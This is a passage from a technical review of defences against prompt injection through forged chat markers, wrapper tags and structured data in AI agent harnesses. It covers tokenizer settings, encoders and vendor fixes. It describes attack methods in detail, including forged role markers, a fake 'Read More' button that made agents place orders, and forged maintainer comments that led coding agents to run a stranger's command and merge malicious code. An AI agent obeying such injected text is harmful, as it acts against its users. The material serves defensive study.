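| Escape | 0.0% | 9.2% | 39.6% | 47.6% | 24.1% |
| Safe encoding | 74.0% | 81.2% | 42.8% | 41.6% | 59.9% |

The score with no defence is low because a model that tries to reproduce a marker may output the reserved id that ends its own turn. Only stripping lowers the total further. Masking and escaping nearly triple the no-defence total, although Yang and colleagues describe string filters as losing accuracy on this kind of text. Neither method preserves the exact characters, so a model cannot copy the block correctly. Both did slightly better than safe encoding on redaction, where the original characters do not matter.

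The probe uses synthetic blocks, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show how often such text occurs in real work. It is probably rare for an assistant that reads mail, but coding agents encounter it much more often because markers appear in chat templates, tokenizer settings, training data, test files and the source code of other agents. quan-ngo-ts reported in *[Bug][Severe]: Disallowed special token found* that Auggie, a coding agent from Augment Code, stopped with an error when a user asked it to view a source file containing an end-of-message marker. The user suggested filtering special tokens out of tool results.

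That would have kept Auggie running but given the model a different file from the one on disk. Many coding agents edit a file by quoting the passage they want to replace, and a passage copied from filtered text will not match the original. Worse, an agent that rewrites the whole file could save it without its markers, which would break a chat template. If a harness must filter, masking is safer here than stripping because the placeholder indicates to the model that something is missing, and the harness can reject any edit that contains the placeholder.

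### Marker stripping in OpenClaw

OpenClaw, an open-source assistant released in late 2025, runs on a user's own computer and can manage calendars, browse the web and execute commands. In February 2026, McCauley and colleagues reported that it did not filter control sequences from outside content. It removed exact copies of the tags it placed around some of that content, but not slightly altered ones.

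OpenClaw's developers have since added a filter that strips the role and turn markers of six common groups of models, according to the *Prompt injection* page of its documentation: Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Phi, GPT-OSS, and Qwen and others that use ChatML. The filter runs in the layer that wraps outside content before it reaches the model. It therefore covers web pages, incoming messages and the output of tools that read files, along with their metadata, and developers do not have to add it to each tool.

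OpenClaw's stated reason for the filter is that self-hosted servers such as vLLM, SGLang and LM Studio sometimes convert typed markers into control tokens, which makes forged turns possible. OpenAI and Anthropic already clean incoming requests, according to the documentation, so the filter matters most to people who run their own models.

The filter can miss markers that are not on its list. The groups named in the documentation do not include DeepSeek, for example. The documentation mentions tool-call tags only for a separate filter, which removes them from the assistant's replies before users see them. The filter also strips markers from files, so an OpenClaw agent asked to repair a chat template may receive it without the markers it is supposed to repair.

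OpenClaw has three settings that let an administrator bypass the protection of outside content, for webhooks, Gmail and scheduled jobs, and it advises against using them in production. Because the stripping happens in the wrapping layer, these settings probably turn it off too. OpenClaw says the filter closes "one specific tokenizer-layer bypass" and does not replace sandboxes or command approval. It also recommends that people who run their own servers turn on any setting that splits or escapes special tokens, which moves the protection from the text to the tokenizer.

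## Encoding untrusted text so that it cannot produce control tokens

A defender who runs the tokenizer can stop untrusted text from opening a turn without changing the text. In the error log from the previous section, the marker "@@user@@" would stay as written, but the model would receive it as several ordinary subwords instead of the single token id that the template inserts at a real boundary.

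### A condition on ids

Yang and colleagues express the goal as a condition on the encoder, the function that turns text into token ids. Let *C* be the set of reserved ids that the chat template emits, and let *E(t)* be the ids that the encoder produces from a text *t*. Untrusted text cannot forge a boundary if

*E(t)* ∩ *C* = ∅ for every text *t* that an attacker can choose.

An encoder for untrusted text must never output a control token's id. A standard tokenizer fails in the simplest case, where the text is just a marker. Yang and colleagues attribute this to using the same encoder for the template, where a marker's text must become its reserved id, and for message content, where it never should.

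A defender can examine the tokenizer's finite vocabulary to prove that no text, out of the infinitely many an attacker could choose, encodes to a control token. A tokenizer gets its ids from the table of added tokens and the subword model. Many subword models use byte-level byte-pair encoding (BPE), which starts from the bytes of the text and repeatedly joins neighbouring pieces according to a fixed list of merges. BPE can therefore output only entries of the base vocabulary. In most tokenizers, the reserved ids are numbered after that vocabulary. In that case, as Zhan and colleagues point out, emptying the table of added tokens is enough to prevent any text from producing a reserved id.

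Filtering *t* against a list of forbidden strings leaves the encoder able to produce every id in *C*, so this method meets the condition only while the list is complete and nothing alters the text after filtering. In tests by Yang and colleagues, string filters and an encoder without the table both blocked every altered marker. The filters' result covers only the strings tested, but the encoder's extends to any text because, without the table, it cannot produce an id in *C*.

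### One option and where to apply it

Hugging Face's "split_special_tokens" option, which Willison dates to version 4.32.0 of Transformers, from August 2023, encodes special tokens in text as ordinary subwords. Willison printed the encoding of Phi-3-mini's assistant marker with the option off and on. The marker was a single id, 32001, with the option off, and six subwords with it on, two for the angle brackets, two for the vertical bars and two for the word "assistant". None of the six is a reserved token, so the encoded text contains no role boundary.

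The option applies to a whole encoding call, so the harness has to choose what goes into each call. Suppose an agent running on Phi-3 reads a web page that contains the assistant marker. The finished prompt then contains that marker twice, once inside the page and once at the end, where the template adds it to start the model's reply.

| How the harness encodes the prompt | Marker from the template | Marker from the page |
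|---|---|---|
| Everything in one call, option off | 32001 | 32001 |
| Everything in one call, option on | six subwords | six subwords |
| The page in its own call with the option on, the rest with it off | 32001 | six subwords |

The first row shows the vulnerability. The second removes it, but also removes the real boundaries that the model needs to tell the turns apart. Only the third row distinguishes the two markers, and it requires the harness to track where the page begins and ends.

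The harness must also join the pieces as token ids, not as text. If it decodes them and sends the result to a server as a string, the server's tokenizer will convert the page's marker back into id 32001. Zhan and colleagues measured this effect on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, with 120 cases for each. Prompts with forged markers split into subwords were 16 to 18 tokens longer on Qwen3 and 31 to 33 longer on Llama than the same text tokenized in one piece. The one-piece versions were shorter because the tokenizer had turned the subwords back into reserved ids. When the prompt contained no split markers, encoding the spans separately added at most one token.

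By default, Hugging Face's function for applying a chat template does not stop untrusted text from producing control tokens. When Yang and colleagues passed forged markers through it, the markers became control tokens in 99.6% of the 256 tokenizers they audited.

An agent's harness has to encode untrusted text separately on every turn, because it usually renders the whole conversation again each time. A page fetched ten steps ago is still in the prompt. If the harness protected only the newest result, a role marker in an older one could become active on the next turn. In AgentDojo, the median run contained six untrusted spans with Qwen3-8B and three with Llama-3.1, and Zhan and colleagues encoded each span separately.

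### Two mistakes that raise no error

Relying on `split_special_tokens` for every marker is a mistake, because the option only splits tokens that are declared special. On Qwen3-8B, the tool-call, tool-result and reasoning tags each still become a single token ID with the option on. A developer who tests the option with a role marker will see it work and may conclude that the tool tags are safe too. The option left 56.6% of the tokenizers in Yang and colleagues' audit open to forgery.

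Two layers of the software use the word "special" differently, according to *How to understand the special tokens?*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum. The low-level tokenizer keeps its own record in one file, and the Python wrapper around it builds a list of special tokens from two others. A developer who checks only the wrapper's list can therefore miss tokens that the lower layer matches. The reliable check, which Zhan and colleagues used, is to encode the text of every added token with the option on and see which ones come back as a single id.

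The second mistake is to bypass the table by calling the BPE model directly. This avoids the search for markers, but it also skips the normaliser and the pre-tokeniser, which normally run before the model. The normaliser converts different encodings of the same character into one form. The pre-tokeniser cuts the text into chunks, and in a byte-level tokenizer it also rewrites each byte as a printable stand-in character. The vocabulary consists of these stand-ins, so a raw space or emoji has no entry.

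Zhan and colleagues found that the direct call drops leading spaces, discards accents that are stored separately from their letters and returns an empty list for an emoji. Role markers usually consist of plain letters and punctuation, which the rewriting doesn't change. A test that uses only markers will therefore pass, even though the agent loses characters from every message written in a language such as Vietnamese. Dropping leading spaces can also break Python code, which uses indentation to mark the structure of a program.

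### The source-aware encoder

Two papers from September 2026 describe encoders that avoid both mistakes. Zhan and colleagues' source-aware encoder uses two versions of the same tokenizer. The normal version encodes text the operator trusts, and a copy without the step that matches added tokens encodes everything else. The copy keeps the pre-tokenizer and the BPE merges, so it encodes ordinary text exactly as the original does.

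For a prompt with one tool result, the harness encodes the result with the copied tokenizer and the text before and after it with the normal one, then joins the three lists of ids in order. The copy's merge rules have no entry for a role marker, so a marker inside the result is split into subwords. It doesn't matter how the token was declared, because the copy has no table in which to look it up. This method needs no training, and decoding returns the original bytes, which is impossible after a filter has deleted a marker.

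For text without markers, the copy produces the same ids as the normal tokenizer. Zhan and colleagues confirmed this on 545 tool outputs from AgentDojo and 17 tool responses from InjecAgent, where the encoder changed no tokens on Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1 or GLM-4.5. They also ran 57 AgentDojo tasks without attacks, and the agent completed 69.0% with the encoder and 64.9% without it. The difference is not statistically significant and is probably noise from the serving software, since an encoder that does not change the ids cannot improve the agent's performance.

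The encoder protects only the spans of the prompt that the harness labels as untrusted. Tool results and retrieved documents are obvious candidates. File names, error messages and tool descriptions from outside servers are easier to overlook, but a template may copy them into the prompt in the same way.

### When a reserved id lies inside the base vocabulary

The assumption behind this construction does not hold for Kimi-K2. Five of its tool-protocol tokens have ids inside the base vocabulary, so the subword model might still output them even with an empty table. For such tokenizers, Zhan and colleagues replace the merges with a shortest-path search.

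For example, the text "abc" might be encoded with a vocabulary of "a", "b", "c", "ab" and "abc", where "abc" is reserved. The positions in the text are numbered from 0, before the first letter, to 3, after the last. Each vocabulary entry that matches part of the text links two positions, so "ab" links 0 to 2 and "abc" links 0 to 3. Every route from 0 to 3 is a way of encoding the text, with one token per link.

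For the text "abc", the shortest route uses the reserved entry alone. The encoder deletes that link before it searches, so it finds "ab" followed by "c" instead. The real encoder does the same with bytes. A route always exists because a byte-level vocabulary contains all 256 single bytes, so the encoder can spell out any text one byte at a time. On Kimi-K2, the method excluded all five ids and restored the original bytes exactly.

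However, the shortest route may differ from the split that BPE would have chosen, because BPE applies its merges in a fixed order and does not try to minimise the number of tokens. The model may then receive familiar words in unfamiliar pieces. Zhan and colleagues cite an experiment in which Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its performance when its input was split at random, which suggests a modest loss at worst. A harness could reduce the loss further by running the merges first and using the path search only if a reserved id appears in the output.

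### Nameless tokenization

Yang and colleagues change the template to mark boundaries with nameless tokens, which they define as vocabulary entries that have an id and a learned vector but no text that any encoder will map to them. The model still receives these tokens at real boundaries, but nobody can produce them by typing.

The method first needs a content encoder. To build one, Yang and colleagues save the tokenizer's settings to a file, empty the table of added tokens, remove the post-processor and load the edited file. The post-processor is a later step that inserts markers such as the beginning-of-text token. If it remained, it could add a reserved id to every piece of content, and the condition on *E(t)* would fail even for harmless text.

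The harness then has to write the real boundaries. Suppose a template opens a tool turn with "@@tool@@", closes it with "@@end@@" and asks for a reply with "@@assistant@@", and the tool result is the log line "Parser stopped at @@user@@ on line 12." The prompt takes shape in this order:

1. The harness renders the template with a placeholder where the log line belongs. The only markers in the rendered text are now the template's own.
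2. It cuts the text at those markers and replaces each one with its reserved id.
3. It puts the log line in place of the placeholder and passes all the remaining text to the content encoder.

The harness finishes searching for markers before it inserts the log line, so it never searches that line for "@@user@@". The model receives the ids that open the tool turn, the subword ids for the complete log line, the id that closes the turn and the id that opens the reply.

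The third step encodes ordinary words from the template together with the content next to them. In Qwen's format, for example, the word "user" is plain text between the start marker and the message. Encoding the two together produces the same tokens as the standard tokenizer, whereas encoding them separately can add a token at the join. On 296 attack-free items, the method reproduced the standard token sequence exactly for all five models that Yang and colleagues tested. One implementation worked for all five because the method uses the template's output, not its code.

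With nameless tokenization, nobody has to label the untrusted parts, because no message can produce a control token, whoever wrote it. But if a harness stores the assistant's earlier tool calls as raw text inside a message, the tags around them become subwords too. The harness should keep the calls in the separate fields that chat templates provide, so that the template writes the tags.

Some templates examine a message's content, for example to trim spaces or look for a reasoning tag, but during the first step they would find only the placeholder. A harness can check for this problem by comparing the result with the standard sequence on harmless conversations that contain such cases. The placeholder should be a random string so that an attacker cannot confuse the substitution by including a copy of it in a message.

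The guarantee covers only the conversion of text to token ids. A caller who can send ids directly to the server can include reserved ones, and any other program that rebuilds the prompt from text can again let untrusted text produce control tokens.

### Rejecting text that contains a marker

A tokenizer can also refuse to encode text that contains a marker, as tiktoken does by default. Its "allowed_special" setting lists the markers to turn into control tokens, and "disallowed_special" lists those that raise an error. If both are empty, tiktoken encodes every marker as ordinary text.

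Refusal trivially satisfies the condition on *E(t)*, because a forbidden text produces no ids. It suits short fields with a narrow purpose, such as a user name or an order number, where a role marker has no legitimate use. It works badly for an agent that reads files. For example, quan-ngo-ts reported that Auggie stopped on a source file with the error "Disallowed special token found".

A user of Sourcegraph's coding tools got an error with the same wording in a repository for learning about language models. The answer in the forum thread *Disallowed special token found* was that the restriction is a deliberate guardrail against prompt injection and that users cannot make exceptions. Someone then suggested an escaping mechanism like the one for HTML. The guardrail stops forged turns, but it also blocks people who build software with language models, who are likely customers for a coding assistant.

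Sometimes the harness itself adds the markers. In a GitHub thread titled *Error*, users of the coding extension Continue got a message that special tags are not allowed in the prompt. They could find none in their text because Continue had generated the tags. The workaround was to replace a line of code with an empty list, which presumably disabled the check for all text, including untrusted text.

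People will predictably want to remove the check when it interrupts ordinary work, and the error message can lead developers to the wrong fix. *Add allowed and disallowed special arguments to BaseOpenAI* lets developers set both options in LangChain, a framework for building applications on language models. The change was made after tiktoken's error broke LangChain users' programs. The error message quoted in the change gives instructions for encoding the text as a special token before those for encoding it as normal text. Following the first instructions with untrusted text creates the vulnerability that the check is meant to prevent.

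PyTorch's fine-tuning library, torchtune, uses the safer configuration. It leaves both settings empty, so tiktoken encodes markers as ordinary text without an error, and torchtune's own code adds the ids for the beginning and end of a sequence. A harness that has to keep the default can catch the error and encode the same text again with both settings empty. If the harness has no access to the tokenizer, it can return a short notice to the model that the file contains a forbidden marker, so that one line in a file does not end the whole session.

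### What current software offers

The main tokenizers and servers differ in how they handle a role marker typed into a message, and in how much of that handling a harness can change.

| Software | What happens to a typed marker | What a harness can use |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's tokenizer | stays ordinary text | control ids that the code inserts directly |
| Hugging Face Transformers | becomes a reserved id | "split_special_tokens", for declared tokens only |
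| tiktoken | raises an error | a setting that encodes it as ordinary text |
| vLLM | becomes a reserved id (version 0.11.0) | prompts sent as token ids |
| SGLang | sometimes becomes a control token, according to OpenClaw | its own tests, before relying on any option |
| llama.cpp | depends on the program that calls the tokenizer | input marking, once a developer turns it on |

Mistral's design comes closest to meeting the condition without extra work, because the code encodes each message separately and inserts the control ids around it. According to Mistral AI, the older versions of the tokenizer add a space each time they encode a piece of text, while the newer Tekken version does not. It is worth checking for the same effect in any harness that encodes spans separately, because an extra space at the start of a file or a search string can matter.

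Mistral's tokenizer provides this protection, so using a Mistral model with a different tokenizer does not guarantee it. When Yang and colleagues tested Ministral-3-8B, a Mistral model, with standard tokenization, its markers became reserved ids when they appeared in a message. All 12 of the model's control tokens are declared special, so Hugging Face's option would at least cover them.

vLLM is the server for which the evidence is clearest. Zhan and colleagues placed six chat and tool markers in user messages and tool results on version 0.11.0, and all six reached the model as reserved ids. A change that would have helped was already under discussion. ruediste (2025), in *[Frontend] Add segments to OpenAI Requests*, proposed that vLLM accept a prompt as a list of segments, each with its own value for "split_special_tokens". The example comes from code completion, where markers show the model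 which gap to fill. The segments that hold the markers have the option off, and the segment with the user's code has it on. This would let a harness send text and still control how the server encodes each piece, though the tool tags would need separate treatment for as long as the option skips undeclared tokens.

Upgrading vLLM to fix the image-placeholder crash is not a substitute for encoding untrusted text so that it cannot produce control tokens, because a server can handle a missing image safely and still turn a typed role marker into its reserved token ID.

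### How llama.cpp tracks the source of each string

llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models on ordinary computers, attacks the problem one step earlier, in the template engine. The engine attaches a flag called "is_input" to every string that comes from a message and carries the flag through the rendering. The documentation of llama.cpp gives the example of a user message that closes its own turn and opens a system turn declaring the user an administrator.

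The output is a list of parts instead of one string. In the example, the first part contains the operator's system message and the marker that opens the user's turn, with its flag off. The second part is the whole malicious message, with its flag on. The third part closes the user's turn and opens the assistant's reply, with its flag off. A program that receives this list can parse markers in the first and third parts and encode the second as ordinary text.

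Flagging text has an advantage over using placeholders because the template works on the real content. If the template changes a message to lower case, for example, the result keeps the message's flag. Ordinary concatenation keeps the parts and their flags separate.

The rule for other operations is weaker. When a template function joins several strings, the result keeps the flag only if every string had it. Taken literally, this is unsafe, because untrusted text joined to a few words from the template would lose its flag, and a marker inside it could become a control token. Keeping the flag if any string had it would be safer, but it would disable real markers that a template builds in this way.

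llama.cpp lists two other limitations. Some templates build a marker by inserting the role's name from the message between two delimiters. The name counts as input, so the assembled marker no longer works. Other templates put a space before a message so that the tokenizer can combine it with the first word. The space now belongs to the template's part and becomes a token of its own, which slightly changes the sequence that the model sees.

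A developer also has to enable the feature with a parameter when loading the messages, and a program has to use the flags. The documentation says only that programs such as llama-server, the project's own server, "can" decide how to treat special tokens. It doesn't say that they do, so a harness developer should test the installed version.

An older change, *tokenizer : special token handling*, made llama.cpp's main program encode the entire prompt with special-token parsing turned on, as in the first row of the Phi-3 table. Minja, another template engine written for projects such as llama.cpp, lists fixing the injection risks of chat templates as a non-goal and warns that people use it at their own risk.

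llama.cpp also sorts tokens when it converts a model from Hugging Face's format. According to the code in *llama : fix pre-tokenization of non-special added tokens*, an added token counts as a control token if the configuration declares it special or if its text looks special. Otherwise it becomes a "user-defined" token. The test of appearance may catch some markers that a model's developers forgot to declare. A tool tag that fails it ends up in the user-defined class, and a switch that turns off only control tokens might leave it whole, as Hugging Face's option does. Flagging the untrusted text correctly would not help in that case.

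### What the harness controls

A harness that hosts its own model can avoid most of these differences by encoding the text itself and sending the server only token ids. The server then has no text to search for markers. Yang and colleagues and Zhan and colleagues both did this in their experiments, and vLLM accepted the ids as the prompt. The harness needs the same tokenizer files as the server, and it must also do work that the server's chat interface normally does, including rendering the template and finding tool calls in the model's output.

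The system also has to protect the interface that accepts token ids. Users who can reach it can send reserved ids directly, without writing any marker as text, and changing the text encoder won't stop them. Only the harness should have access to the interface, and outside text should reach it only through the content encoder.

With a hosted service that accepts only strings, the harness controls much less. It can put each tool result in the field meant for tool results, which gives the provider the information needed to encode it safely. Pasting a web page into the user's message loses that information. The rest depends on the provider, which may encode markers as ordinary text, remove them, reject the request or convert them into control tokens. All of these except rejection can look identical in the harness's logs, so the developer has to infer from the model's behaviour which one applies,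 and check again when the provider changes its model or software.

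## Tags the harness adds and text it parses

Control tokens mark only the boundaries for which a model's developers reserved vocabulary entries. A harness adds many more boundaries in plain text. It may put XML-style tags around a web page, write a sender's name above a message or a path above a file, insert reminders inside its own tags, or replace old turns with a summary. These additions normally have no reserved id, so the tokenizer splits them into ordinary subwords no matter who writes them. If a web page contains the harness's closing tag, even a perfect content encoder turns the copy into the same kind of tokens as the original.

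### Four ways to protect a wrapper

Suppose a harness puts each web page between `<page>` and `</page>`, and the agent reads a tutorial that contains the text `Try "</page>" here`. A program that looks for the first closing tag would end the page in the middle of that line.

| Protection | Text the model receives |
|---|---|
| None | `<page>Try "</page>" here</page>` |
| Escaping | `<page>Try "&lt;/page&gt;" here</page>` |
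| Random delimiter | `<page-9c41e7>Try "</page>" here</page-9c41e7>` |
| JSON | `{"page": "Try \"</page>\" here"}` |
| Marking every word | `Try^"</page>"^here` |

If the harness escapes every angle bracket in the content, the content cannot contain a tag, so a strict parser will always find the real closing tag first. A model may still read the escaped form as a tag, because its training data includes many web pages where escaped brackets stand for real ones. Escaping XML tags weakened the code-word attack only modestly in Rashidi's tests on GPT-4o mini.

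A random delimiter leaves the content unchanged, which makes it suitable for source code. If it contains *b* random bits and the attacker's text includes *n* different guesses, the chance that one is right is at most *n*/2^*b*. With 64 bits, a page containing a million guesses would succeed about once in 18 trillion attempts. This assumes that the attacker wrote the page without knowing the delimiter. A fresh delimiter for each tool result is therefore safer than one for the whole session, because an agent that quotes an old delimiter in public doesn't reveal the next one. The harness should store each delimiter with its result, since changing it on every turn would stop the server from reusing work it has already done on the prompt. The bound applies only when tags are compared exactly, and a model may mistake a similar tag for the real one.

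A JSON serialiser puts a backslash before each quotation mark inside a string. A parser then recovers the original text as the value of a single field, so the text cannot add a field of its own. This guarantee requires a real serialiser, because pasting text between two quotation marks provides no protection. The model, however, sees only a backslash before some of the quotation marks, which is a weak signal.

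*Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) introduced marking every word. Spotlighting covers several methods that change untrusted text, explain the change in the system prompt, and instruct the model there not to obey anything in that text. The simplest version only puts delimiters around the text. Datamarking replaces all its whitespace with a character such as a caret, and a third version encodes the whole text, for example in base64.

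Datamarking ensures that every real space and line break in the text a parser receives came from the harness, so the data cannot start a new line. Base64 also rules out wrapper tags and most role markers, because its output contains only letters, digits, plus signs, slashes and equals signs, with no angle brackets, square brackets or quotation marks. Neither method stops a model from obeying what it reads, since a model that can summarise encoded text can also follow instructions in it.

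Hines and colleagues tested the methods on 1,000 synthetic documents containing instructions to drop the task and return a keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents, delimiters roughly halved the attack success rate from around 60%. Datamarking reduced it from about 50% to 3.1%, and base64 reduced it to zero. However, GPT-3.5 Turbo did much worse at ordinary tasks on base64 text, while GPT-4 performed well. Hines and colleagues recommend against using delimiters alone, because an attacker who learns the system prompt can insert matching ones.

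These results come from 2023 models and a very simple attack. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a variant that inserts a marking token every eight characters in an email's sender, subject and body. The variant worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the injected trigger phrases. The marks may therefore help more by garbling the attack than by identifying the text's source to the model.

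*AgentShield* (2026) reports that AgentDojo's built-in spotlighting, which uses delimiter tags and a warning, had inconsistent effects across models and in one case raised attack success. Attackers can also defeat spotlighting by wording the injection better. One successful attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) presented the injected email as a notification that had to be sent before the agent could answer.

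*How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) lists spotlighting as one layer of defence, alongside detectors and limits on the damage an attack can do. According to Microsoft's documentation, the version in its Azure service encodes documents in base64 and is off by default. It also adds tokens to each prompt, as expected, since base64 uses four characters for every three bytes. Datamarking is a poor choice for coding agents, because spaces and line breaks carry meaning in many programming languages.

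### OpenClaw's wrapper

OpenClaw combines several of these protections. Its wrapper usually begins with a notice that the content comes from an untrusted source and that the model should not treat it as instructions. The wrapper then has an opening tag in triple angle brackets, lines for the source, sender and subject, a row of hyphens, the content and a closing tag. In newer versions, both tags carry the same random identifier of 16 hexadecimal digits (64 bits). The harness also replaces line breaks in the sender and subject with spaces, so neither can start a new line.

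A strict parser would need only the identifier, but a model might accept a tag with the wrong one, so OpenClaw also replaces any copy of its tags in the content, with or without an identifier. The developers must therefore guess what else a model might accept. Mint Security's *When AI Agents Browse Unprotected*, an audit of version 2026.2.9, found that a tag with two angle brackets instead of three passed through unchanged. *fix(security): harden replaceMarkers() to catch space/underscore boundary marker variants* later extended the search to tags with altered spacing, and OpenClaw's *fix: harden external content marker sanitization* dealt with invisible characters that split a tag.

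The larger problem in Mint Security's audit was text that never reached the wrapper. OpenClaw wrapped pages that its own web tool fetched, but not the output of shell commands. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, has an instruction file that tells agents to fetch posts with a shell command, so those posts arrived without tags or a warning. Mint Security cites an estimate that about 2.6% of Moltbook posts contained hidden injections. One of OpenClaw's search providers also bypassed the wrapper until version 2026.2.12.

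Shared contacts and locations bypassed it too. Imperva's *Compromise OpenClaw with Prompt Injections in Message Objects* explains that OpenClaw wrote a contact into the user's message as a short tag containing a name and a number. Names can contain angle brackets, so an attacker could create a contact whose name closed the tag and continued with text that appeared to come from the user. Phones show only the start of a long name, so the victim didn't see the rest. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview ignored the researchers' instruction to download and run a script when they hid it in an image, but followed it when they put it in a contact's name. OpenClaw's fix, in version 2026.4.23, moved names and location labels out of the message into a structured channel for untrusted metadata.

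GitLab's *GHSA-jf56-mccx-5f3f* (2026) describes another flaw, which required no forged tag. OpenClaw put the contents of certain incoming events into its trusted "System:" channel instead of treating them as untrusted. Only authenticated senders could exploit this, but delimiters don't help when the harness itself attaches the wrong label. A harness that wraps every tool result and event by default, and lists the few sources it exempts, is safer than one that relies on each tool's developer to call the wrapper.

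### When a model reads escaped text as structure

An attacker can also forge a fact that the user's task depends on, without changing the task itself. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) call this agent data injection in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*. Suppose a tool returns the comments on a GitHub issue as JSON, with an author and a body for each. The attacker controls only the body of one comment, and fills it with text that looks like the end of that comment and the start of another by the project's maintainer. The serialiser escapes the quotation marks, so a JSON parser still finds one comment, but a model may read it as two.

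Choi and colleagues tested six models on 112 JSON cases, most of them built from real services' data, and 45 cases in which a web page appears as a numbered list of elements. They asked the models questions such as who wrote the first comment, and counted an attack as a success when the model returned the attacker's data.

| Model | Attack success, JSON | Attack success, web elements |
|---|---|---|
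| GPT-5.2 | 41.8% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 40.3% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.3% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.3% | 93.3% |

Web agents do not escape the real delimiters, so the web figures come from forgeries that copied them exactly. The JSON figures are more surprising, because a backslash preceded every quotation mark in the forgery. The choice of character made little difference on GPT-5.2. Forgeries with curly quotation marks succeeded in 43.3% of JSON cases and those with dollar signs in 38.8%, although a parser would accept neither character. On web elements, altered delimiters cut the success rate from 100% to between 20.0% and 53.3%.

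The shape of the whole record mattered more in JSON. Across the six models, complete forged objects succeeded in 31.3% to 43.3% of cases, while loose fields that did not form a valid object succeeded in 11.8% to 20.0%. Models evidently recognise a familiar pattern and tolerate errors in its punctuation, which is useful for reading untidy data.

The attack also worked on real products that number the elements of a page in order: Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser. Choi and colleagues posted a product review containing a line that looked like a "Read More" button but carried the number of the real "Buy Now" button. An agent asked only to summarise the reviews clicked it and placed an order. The attack failed on ChatGPT Atlas, which gives elements random identifiers.

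The coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI ran a stranger's command after a forged comment attributed it to a maintainer. They also merged a malicious code change without reading it, because its description contained an imitation of a tool call and a result showing a harmless change. The agents asked for approval first, but Claude Code's request repeated the false claim that the maintainer had suggested the command. Because the models ran on the providers' servers, it is unclear whether the imitated tool tags arrived as control tokens or as ordinary text. Encoding could stop the forgery only if they arrived as control tokens. Choi told The Hacker News in July 2026 that the team had not heard of any fix, shipped or planned.

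### Defences against agent data injection

Choi and colleagues then ran 108 such attacks in a modified AgentDojo, with GPT-5.2 as the agent's model.

| Defence | How it works | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | no added protection | 49.1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | classifies incoming text | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | compares actions with the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | plans before it reads outside data | 40.7% |
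| Random field names | adds an unpredictable suffix to each field name | 28.7% |
| CaMeL, no policy | hides untrusted data from the model that chooses tools | 25.0% |
| CaMeL, normal | also tracks where data comes from | 23.1% |
| Progent | restricts tool calls by policy | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict | also tracks indirect influence | 0.0% |

The benchmark's 935 existing attacks, which inject instructions, succeeded only 0.2% of the time with no added defence. The contrast probably overstates the difference between the two kinds of attack, because the older set is public and model developers have had time to train against it. Even so, the detectors were clearly aimed at a different kind of attack from the new ones. Prompt Guard flagged 326 of the 935 older attacks and none of the 108 new ones. AlignmentCheck referred 14 of the new ones to a human, but gave the right reason for only one.

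Strict CaMeL stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 36.5% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% with no defence. It completed 83.3% with random field names and 81.4% with Progent. The normal version of CaMeL did worse than its design should allow because a bug dropped the labels on some untrusted data.

Random field names did much better in the single-question tests. With a six-character suffix on each name and an instruction to trust only names that had it, the attack success rate on JSON fell to 3.0% or less. It stayed that low even when the attacker had the correct suffix, so the added instruction may explain much of the drop. On web elements, the suffix's secrecy clearly mattered, because a correct guess brought the attack success rate back to between 60% and 100%.

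In the full agent test, most of the attacks that still worked against random field names added an item to a list that the agent processed as a whole, such as a fake transaction in an account history. The agent included the fake transaction in the total even though its field names lacked the right suffix. A harness can prevent this kind of error by parsing the data and computing the total in ordinary code, which treats the fake transaction as part of a text field.

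Stripping quotation marks, brackets and similar characters from untrusted fields also reduced attack success, to at most 3.0% on JSON and 26.7% on web elements. But it corrupted much of the data, because URLs and file paths need some of those characters. Accuracy on harmless web questions fell from at least 97.8% to between 67.2% and 80.6%.

### Templates that search the messages

A model reads structure loosely, but exact parsers in the harness also cause trouble when they look for structure in text that others can influence. A chat template can parse such text before the tokenizer runs. The template published with the original Qwen3 models checks earlier assistant messages for a closing reasoning tag if the harness has not supplied the reasoning in a separate field. It treats text before the tag as reasoning and text after the last such tag as the answer. It then omits the reasoning from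 the prompt for turns before the user's latest question.

This goes wrong when an answer mentions the tag, for example to explain Qwen3's format to a user. The next prompt then omits everything in that answer up to the mention. An attacker could cause the same loss by getting the agent to quote the tag from a page. Encoding the content safely does not help, because the template has already cut the string by then. The harness can avoid the search by always filling the "reasoning_content" field, using an empty string if there is no reasoning.

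If a user message begins and ends with the tags for a tool result, the template does not count it as a new question, which can change how much old reasoning stays in the prompt.

Qwen3 users can type "/think" or "/no_think" to turn reasoning on or off, but the template contains no code for these commands. The model learned in training to respond to them, so they are ordinary text with no reserved id. They can arrive in a document that the user pastes into a message. Qwen3's template places tool results inside a user turn, so a command on a web page might work too, and a developer who depends on reasoning should test for this. The template also has an "enable_thinking" variable, which message text cannot set. Turning it off inserts an empty reasoning block and overrides the typed commands, and leaving it on lets them work.

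### Tool calls quoted in an answer

Many harnesses and servers find tool calls by searching the model's decoded output for a pair of tags with structured data between them. Suppose a user asks an agent to explain a web page about tool calling, and the agent quotes an example from the page. If the example names a tool that the agent has, the quote may be parsed as a call and run. An attacker can therefore trigger a tool call just by getting the model to repeat some text.

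Searching the output for the tags' reserved ids is better than searching for their characters, because the parser then ignores tags that the model spelled out in subwords. But a model copying a marker may still output the reserved id, as Yang and colleagues found with end-of-turn markers. The parser should therefore accept calls only where the model's format allows them, and never in text that the harness has already classified as reasoning or as a quotation. Any call it accepts should still go through the same permission checks as other calls.

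If a hosted service returns tool calls in a separate field, the harness doesn't have to search the reply for them, but the provider's software does. Cleaning up the reply afterwards can't stop a call that the parser has already run. OpenClaw's filter for leaked tool-call tags, for example, runs only when the reply is delivered.

### Saved transcripts and summaries

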